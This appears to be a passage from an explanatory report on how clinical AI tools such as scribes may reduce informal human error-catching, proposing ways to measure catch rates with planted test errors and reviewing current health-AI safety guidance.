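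**The doctor reads the draft back before signing it.** She could say "I have you down as allergic to penicillin, and it's your left knee", and then ask what is missing, so that the patient can correct omissions as well as errors. If this took 45 seconds per patient, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend 15 minutes on it, which is almost all the note-writing time that scribe users saved in the five-centre study. Some patients will say yes to everything, especially if they are in a hurry or a relative is listening.

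**Colleagues get protected time to confer.** If three doctors have each seen a similar puzzling case, a regular meeting gives them a chance to find out. I-PASS suggests that organised conversation can reduce errors, and Penda's training sessions may have helped clinicians use AI Consult. But meetings fail if people are afraid to speak, as happened at one of the practices Jordan's team described. A weekly half-hour meeting of ten clinicians also takes five hours of their combined time, equivalent to fifteen 20-minute appointments.

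### How to measure the loss

An organisation that wants to know what it has lost should start measuring before it introduces the AI. For several weeks, observers could record each error that someone catches, who caught it and what made them notice it. As in the coronary care study, this would reveal catches that incident reports miss, but not the overall catch rate.

To estimate that, the organisation could plant test errors, such as the wrong knee in a draft note, and see who notices. This would need ethical approval. Staff should know about the tests but not which errors are planted, and managers shouldn't use the results to punish anyone. Someone must track every planted error and remove it before it can affect care. Riskier errors, such as a tenfold overdose, should be tested in simulations instead, with actors as patients. Some tests should remove a fact rather than change one, because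 omissions are common in AI notes and hard to catch.

The organisation would repeat the test after introducing the AI, using errors of the same kinds and difficulty. Here is an invented example:

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 200 | 200 |
| Caught by formal checks | 80 | 110 |
| Caught through informal channels | 60 | 20 |
| Missed, then removed by the test team | 60 | 70 |
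| Overall catch rate | 70% | 65% |

If managers counted only formal checks, they would see the catch rate rise from 40% to 55%. But informal channels used to catch half of the errors that formal checks missed, and now catch 22%. By the break-even formula, the clinic would need to start with about 14% fewer errors for the same number to get through.

The fall in informal catches is too large to be due to chance, but the fall in the overall rate could be. With 200 planted errors in each period, the true change could be anything from a 14-point fall to a 4-point rise. The clinic would need about 1,400 planted errors in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a real five-point fall. Few clinics could manage that alone, so several would have to pool their results. The study should also include clinics that haven't adopted the AI, to help show whether something else, such as staffing, changed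 the rate.

Another way to compare groups is to use a silent mode like Penda's, in which the same software checks for errors everywhere but shows its warnings to only some clinicians. It will miss errors that aren't apparent from the record, and withholding warnings raises an ethical problem. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician in Penda's comparison group. The software had raised several red alerts that the clinician couldn't see. Anyone who runs a silent check should decide in advance when someone must intervene.

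### What current guidance asks for

In 2025, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group that develops standards for medical AI, published guidance on using AI responsibly in health care. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) describes the guidance as treating unsafe recommendations, failing or declining performance, and near misses as patient safety events. This definition would cover an AI summary that leaves out an allergy, but it would cover a nurse no longer phoning the doctor only if an error followed and someone reported it.

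In their white paper from Duke University, Joyce and colleagues recommend that health systems keep an inventory of their AI tools, make named people responsible for each one, test tools locally, monitor them after deployment, and give staff an easy way to report strange outputs. Duke's hospitals have added an AI flag to their ordinary safety reports so that a specialist can help investigate, and they track harm and near misses on a dashboard.

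Joyce and colleagues recognise some of the problems with relying on people to catch errors, warning that automation bias can weaken human review. They also point out that patients and families are often the first to detect harm but may not know that AI was involved in their care, which makes it harder to report a problem with the AI.

But the white paper doesn't ask hospitals to count who catches errors, or to check whether informal catches decline after they introduce AI. A dashboard of near misses could make a hospital look safer when people stop catching errors, because many near misses are errors that somebody caught.

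*Déjà Vu* (Poon, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons for AI from the introduction of electronic records. It urges organisations to respect the human element, prepare their staff and build for the long term. It also warns that health workers now have less capacity for new work, which is a good reason to keep any monitoring simple. Months before they introduce an AI tool, hospitals could start by adding two questions to their existing safety reports: who noticed the error, and how?
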